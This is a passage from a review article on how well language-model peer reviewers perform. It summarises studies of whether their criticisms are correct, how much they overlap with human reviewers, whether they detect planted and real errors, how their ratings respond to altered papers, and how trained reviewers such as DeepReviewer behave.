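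A fixed model's ratings can also stop matching those of its conference when the usual level of ratings or the scale changes, as both have at ICLR. Retraining on newer reviews would address this, but the developers would then have to check the new version's acceptance threshold again.

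## Whether the criticisms are correct and explain the score

A model can give a paper the same rating every time and still give bad reasons for it. A criticism may be false, or it may be true but have had no influence on the rating, and each possibility needs its own test. Guo describes a case in which four prompted models all identified the same discrepancy between a prize-winning paper's abstract and a later section, but rated the paper 4, 4, 3 and 2 on ICLR's four-point scale.

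### What 45 scientists thought of the criticisms

The most direct evidence on correctness comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, which appeared in May 2026. In it, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature-family journals. The journals' own reviewers wrote some of the criticisms, and three prompted models wrote the rest. Each model worked as an agent that could open the manuscript, the supplementary files and any submitted code, and could search the web except for the publisher's site. It could make at most five criticisms per paper.

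The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated. They then rated the significance of correct criticisms from 0 to 2 and, for those that scored above 0, judged whether the evidence was sufficient. A criticism met the combined standard if it was correct, scored 2 for significance and had sufficient evidence. The scientists also chose each paper's best and worst human reviewer. The last column of the table comes from a later benchmark on 78 papers, in which an AI judge replaced the scientists.

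| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance (0–2) | Met combined standard | Same standard, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% | – |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% | 53.4% |

GPT-5.2 made more mistakes than the top-rated human reviewer, but its correct criticisms were more often important. All three models scored higher than that reviewer on the combined standard, though only GPT-5.2's lead is statistically significant.

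The limit of five criticisms probably helped the models. Human reviews contained 8.8 points on average, including minor ones, while the models made 4.2 and could choose their strongest. Averaging by paper, which the researchers argue removes this asymmetry, cannot remove the effect of leaving out weak points. The human reviewers made more criticisms that met the combined standard. Each time a scientist assessed a paper, an average of about 5.0 of the top-rated reviewer's points met it, compared with about 2.4 of GPT-5.2's.

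The scientists also knew which reviews came from AI. Two scientists judging the same criticism agreed on its significance level only 60% of the time. The models may have seen some of the published papers in training, since the earliest are from 2020.

Many of the AI reviewers' mistakes came from not knowing a field's customs. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The expert replied that CERN keeps this material internal and does not expect authors to release it. In other cases the models overlooked part of the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air-quality study for not correcting a known bias in climate models, although the paper described the correction and gave an equation for it. But scientists praised the models for checking code, which one scientist said would take too long to do regularly.

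The AI judge makes newer models easier to test, but its scores are not interchangeable with the scientists'. It passed 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, whereas the scientists passed 60.0%. The benchmark may have used newly generated reviews, but that is unlikely to explain the 29-point gap. GPT-5.4's score of 93.8% on the same benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it would satisfy experts more often than GPT-5.2 did.

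Guo also used GPT-6.1 Sol to check the weaknesses listed by Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 against the text of 30 papers. It rated 87% of the weaknesses from Opus 4.6 as supported by the text and 8% as contradicted. For Opus 5.5, the figures were 83% and 5%. These figures are close to the scientists' verdicts on Opus 4.5, but a weakness that the text supports may still be unimportant.

### What the overlap figures measure

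The 45-scientist study reports that two human reviewers overlap by about 3% and that one human covers 25.8% of another's criticisms. Both figures can be true because they have different denominators. Suppose two reviewers each make ten criticisms and have three in common. Pairing each criticism from one with each criticism from the other gives 100 pairs, of which three match, so the *pair overlap* is 3%. But three of the first reviewer's ten criticisms also appear in the second review, so the *coverage* is 30%.

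| Reviewers | Pair overlap | Coverage | Coverage, same part of the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 3.4% | 25.8% | 43.8% |
| A human and an AI reviewer | 5.1% | 27.1% | 64.2% |
| Two AI reviewers | 20.9% | – | – |

The first two columns count only cases where both reviewers make the same complaint about the same part of the paper. The last column also counts different complaints about the same part. GPT-5.4 matched the complaints, and the researchers corrected the results for its error rate.

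An AI reviewer recovers about as many of a human's points as another human does, while making half as many criticisms. It recovers a larger share of the points that scientists considered good, including 36.3% of those that met the combined standard. Three AI reviewers together commented on the same parts of the paper as 83.0% of the human criticisms, but made the same criticism in only 46.3% of cases. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart. Scientists judged 81.8% of these correct, so a benchmark that counts every unmatched criticism as an error would penalise many correct ones.

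*Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) shows that the measured similarity between reviews depends heavily on how it is defined, because reviews can repeat each other's criticisms more often without becoming more similar overall. The overlap between criticisms in ICLR reviews rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027, or from 33.6% to 44.0% if comments on the same part of the paper also count. Yet the average embedding similarity between whole reviews of the same paper hardly changed (0.65 and 0.66).

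### Finding errors planted in papers

Expert judgements show how often a model's criticisms are right, but not how many errors it misses. Researchers measure missed errors by planting known ones in papers. Alharbi, whose audit of author identity appeared in August 2026, also did this with two prompted models. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test at Sakana AI to evaluate their own prompted reviewing system.

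| | Alharbi | Teo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large | A system based on Claude Sonnet 4, and three older systems based on OpenAI models |
| Papers | 55 from ICLR 2026 | 257 from five conferences, 2024–25 |
| Errors | 145: conflicting numbers, invalid statistics, reversed conclusions, misdescribed figures | 1,164 contradictions, graded by distance from the paper's main claims |
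| Counted as found | One review identifies the place and nature of the error | At least one of four reviews identifies the contradiction |
| Found | 12.1%, or 22.2% when told to check for such errors | Over 70% of contradictions in main claims by the Claude system, fewer of the others |

The gap between 12.1% and 70% is weak evidence about the models by themselves. Allowing four attempts makes a large difference. If each review independently had a 12.1% chance of finding an error, at least one of four reviews would find it in 40% of cases (1 − 0.879⁴). A contradiction in a paper's main claim is also easier to notice than a changed number. Alharbi's two models were well behind the best available by the time the audit appeared.

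Alharbi's results varied greatly by type of error. Pixtral detected about two thirds of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with p = 0.08, while Qwen detected less than a third. Neither model detected any of the reversed trends. Pixtral had also proposed the errors and judged whether the reviews had found them, which may have given it an advantage. However, a human check confirmed 92% of a sample of its judgements.

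Giving the models the figures made their reviews worse. The models found fewer errors, and Qwen's scores rose by 0.5 to 0.9 points, reaching an average of 8.1 for one group of papers that human reviewers had rated 5.6. When the models received only the text, half of their reviews still described figures, although the instructions were to write "not assessable".

Teo and colleagues credit their results to both the language model and the design of their system, which reads the paper three times before writing a review. To separate the two effects, they put Claude into the simplest of the older systems, and that system's detection rate rose considerably. But they also stopped it from truncating papers, so some of the gain may come from processing more of the text.

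All the systems did worse on real errors. On papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv because of a mistake, the Claude system identified the stated mistake in 16.1% of cases, or 26.1% if similar problems counted. Most of these papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, outside the field the systems were designed for, and some withdrawal notices were vague. Planted errors may also be easier to spot because they interrupt the text. Human raters found that 34% of a sample of the contradictions did not fit the surrounding sentences.

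Teo and colleagues argue that developers should judge AI reviewers by the errors they find rather than by how closely their reviews resemble human ones. Their comparison supports this. AgentReview, one of the older systems, came closest to human reviews in meaning and wording, but its reviews barely reflected human ratings and it found far fewer contradictions than the Claude system. This matters for trained reviewers such as OpenReviewer, because their training rewards resemblance. But error detection is also an incomplete standard, because it does not cover whether a paper is original or important. And unless human reviewers take the same test, readers cannot tell whether a detection rate of 12% or 70% is better or worse than theirs.

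### Ratings of incomplete and altered papers

If a rating depends on a paper's content, removing or damaging the evidence should change the rating. In the 2024 test by Ye and colleagues, three systems built on GPT-4o lowered their ratings only slightly when they were given papers without the methods or results. The table also shows their ratings when given only the title.

| Average rating | LLM Review | AI Scientist | AgentReview |
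|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 4.35 | 2.96 | 4.83 |
| Title, abstract and introduction | 5.11 | 3.36 | 5.76 |
| Whole paper | 5.34 | 3.41 | 5.82 |

A paper's title alone received a rating more than 80% as high as the whole paper's. When Ye and colleagues gave LLM Review an empty paper, it still praised a "novel methodology" and good writing. Three other models from 2024 rated papers without methods and results at least 95% as highly as the full papers, and Llama-3.1-70B rated them higher than the full papers.

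However, reading the results might raise the ratings of good papers and lower those of bad ones by the same amount, leaving the average unchanged. The systems also gave most papers similar ratings, which left little room for a difference. The test shows that missing evidence did not lower ratings much on average, but it does not show that the models ignored the evidence when they had it.

In *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) took 508 whole papers accepted at ICLR 2024 and damaged one aspect at a time. They exaggerated the contribution, removed or obscured technical details, or added typing errors and disorganised text. GPT-4o then reviewed the originals and the altered versions.

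The model's overall ratings fell by 0.04, 0.07 and 0.04 points out of 10. Removing technical details should have lowered the soundness score but had no measurable effect on it. It lowered the presentation score instead, so the model seems to have treated the missing details as a writing problem.

In another experiment, GPT-4o acted as area chair and also read the human reviews and the authors' reply. With a prompt that asked only for an overall score, changing a positive recommendation in the reviews to a strong rejection lowered the score by 1.65 points, while adding false criticisms to the reviews raised the score by 0.27. The score therefore depended much more on the reviewers' recommendation than on their arguments. When the model had to score each aspect of the paper separately, changing the recommendation had almost no effect (−0.01).

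The closest test on current models is narrower. Guo deleted the authors' statements of limitations and negative results from 21 papers, and compared the effect with deleting the same amount of background text. The percentiles from GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra fell by 1.1 points on average, and those from Claude Opus 5.5 by 1.4, but both intervals include zero. This is reassuring for authors, since admitting a limitation did not measurably lower a paper's percentile. It is weaker evidence about how the models reason, because a good reviewer might find a limitation whether or not the authors mention it.

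Current models' criticisms correlate with their ratings to some extent. For each of the four models that Guo studied most closely, criticisms of evaluation methods were 13 to 20 percentage points more common in reviews that rated the paper 1 or 2 than in those that rated it 3 or 4. Like Guo's critique swap, this correlation does not show that the criticisms caused the ratings.

### How closely human ratings follow the text

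A model trained on human reviews can learn how criticisms relate to ratings only to the extent that the two are related in those reviews. *Decoupling Scores and Text* (Wen, 2026) compared how well ratings and review text predict decisions, using more than 30,000 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2025. The best model using ratings was correct 91% of the time, and the best using text was correct 81% of the time. Predicting rejection for every 2025 paper would have been correct about 68% of the time.

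The 91% comes from a small network trained on ratings from earlier years and the 81% from a prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the ten-point gap is between different kinds of model. For a like-for-like comparison, the table uses each model's best result from text.

| Model | From ratings | From review text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo, prompted | 76% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 81% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 84% | 81% |
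| GPT-5, prompted | 86% | 78% |
| Best model trained for the task | 91.0% | 73.1% |

The gap averages only three points for the prompted models. Their results are all whole percentages, which suggests a test on about 100 papers, so differences of this size could be chance. The gap for the trained models is 18 points. Part of that is expected, because area chairs see the ratings when they decide, and a cut-off at an average rating of 5.8 already predicts their decisions correctly 90.7% of the time.

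Wen attributes the weaker result from text to politeness. Even in reviews of rejected papers, positive words outnumber negative ones, so a fatal objection can be hard to spot among the compliments. This is plausible, but counting positive and negative words is a crude way to measure criticism, because a sentence like "The proof assumes what it sets out to show" contains no obviously negative word.

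Teo and colleagues measured the connection between reviews' text and scores more directly by giving GPT-4.1 the text of human reviews without the scores and asking it to guess the ratings. The rank correlations between the guesses and the real ratings were 0.60 for ICML 2025, 0.70 for NeurIPS 2024 and 0.75 for ICLR 2025. The text therefore conveys much of the reviewers' opinion, but similar wording can accompany different scores.

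A model trained on such reviews is likely to learn the same loose connection between criticisms and rating, so it can produce typical versions of both without deriving one from the other. DeepReviewer's developers tried to strengthen this connection with synthetic reasoning, but the models that generated the reasoning had been given the human verdict.

### Predicting the quality of a review

If software could recognise a good review, developers could use it to select training examples or reward better criticism. For *RottenReviews*, Ebrahimi, Sadeghian and colleagues had 18 researchers in artificial intelligence and machine learning rate 753 human reviews of 200 papers. They then tested whether models could predict the overall quality scores. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of two lists and is 1 when the order is the same and 0 when there is no relation.

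Linear regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, both scored above 0.45. They used only measurable features of the review, such as its length, politeness, number of questions and similarity to the paper's abstract. GPT-4o reached 0.38. A Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the human quality scores, did better than GPT-4o but worse than the simple models.

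Length explains much of this result. Across all the reviews, length alone had a tau of 0.51 with overall quality. Longer reviews often contain more useful detail, but Ebrahimi and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which people also preferred reviews lengthened with uninformative text. The raters saw only each paper's title and abstract, so they could not check most criticisms against the paper. A reward based on the raters' scores could teach a model to write long reviews that look thorough, whether or not the criticisms are true.

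The result also does not show that fine-tuning is unsuitable for the task. A few hundred examples are enough to fit a regression but very few for fine-tuning a language model. The fine-tuned Llama judged reviews, not papers, so its score is not evidence about trained reviewers such as OpenReviewer.

### Tests on trained reviewers

The 45-scientist study, the two tests of error detection, and the experiments by Ye, Li and Guo all evaluated prompted models. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) also included two trained reviewers, Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer.

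They used GPT-4o-mini to damage the reasoning in 133 accepted papers while changing as little text as possible, which produced 391 flawed versions. Some edits made a claim broader than the evidence allowed, for example by turning "outperforms text-only baselines" into "outperforms all existing models". Others weakened a result but kept the conclusion drawn from it. Another 540 versions had only harmless changes, such as British spelling or a different layout.

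Dycke and Gurevych then compared each system's review of the original paper with its reviews of the edited versions. A system that detected the flaws should comment more on soundness, make fewer positive statements and lower its score. None of the 12 set-ups changed its reviews significantly more for the flawed versions than for the harmless ones on any of these measures.

To check that the method could detect a reaction, they built an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the planted flaw and lowered its score. Its average reaction to the flaws differed from its reaction to harmless edits by 1.70 standard deviations. The difference was 0.13 for Reviewer2, the highest of the real systems, and 0.04 for DeepReviewer.

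These results rule out a strong reaction to the flaws, but not an occasional one. A system that behaved like the artificial reviewer for one flaw in 15 and ignored the rest would have an average difference of about 0.11. That difference would go undetected more often than not in a sample of this size. The flaws were also not always clear-cut. Human checkers judged that 90% of a sample of edits damaged the paper's soundness, but they often disagreed about which ones.

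DeepReviewer's reviews also changed considerably after edits that left the science unchanged. Of all the points made in the reviews before and after such an edit, only 27% appeared in both, compared with up to 57% for GPT-4o-mini. Some of this variation may come from randomness in how DeepReviewer chooses words, since Dycke and Gurevych turned randomness off for the prompted models but kept DeepReviewer's default settings. Either way, an author may find most of the criticisms in one DeepReviewer review missing from the next.

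Altered-paper tests on PaperScorer, such as Yang and Wang's deletion of experimental results, covered only its scores, because it writes no criticisms.

There is also little evidence on whether the criticisms made by trained reviewer models are true. Most of it comes from the human check of ReviewAdvisor in 2021 and GPT-5.4's grading of PaperCritic. None of the tests in this section covered OpenReviewer or CycleReviewer. Dycke and Gurevych have released their edited papers, so other researchers could run both models on them.
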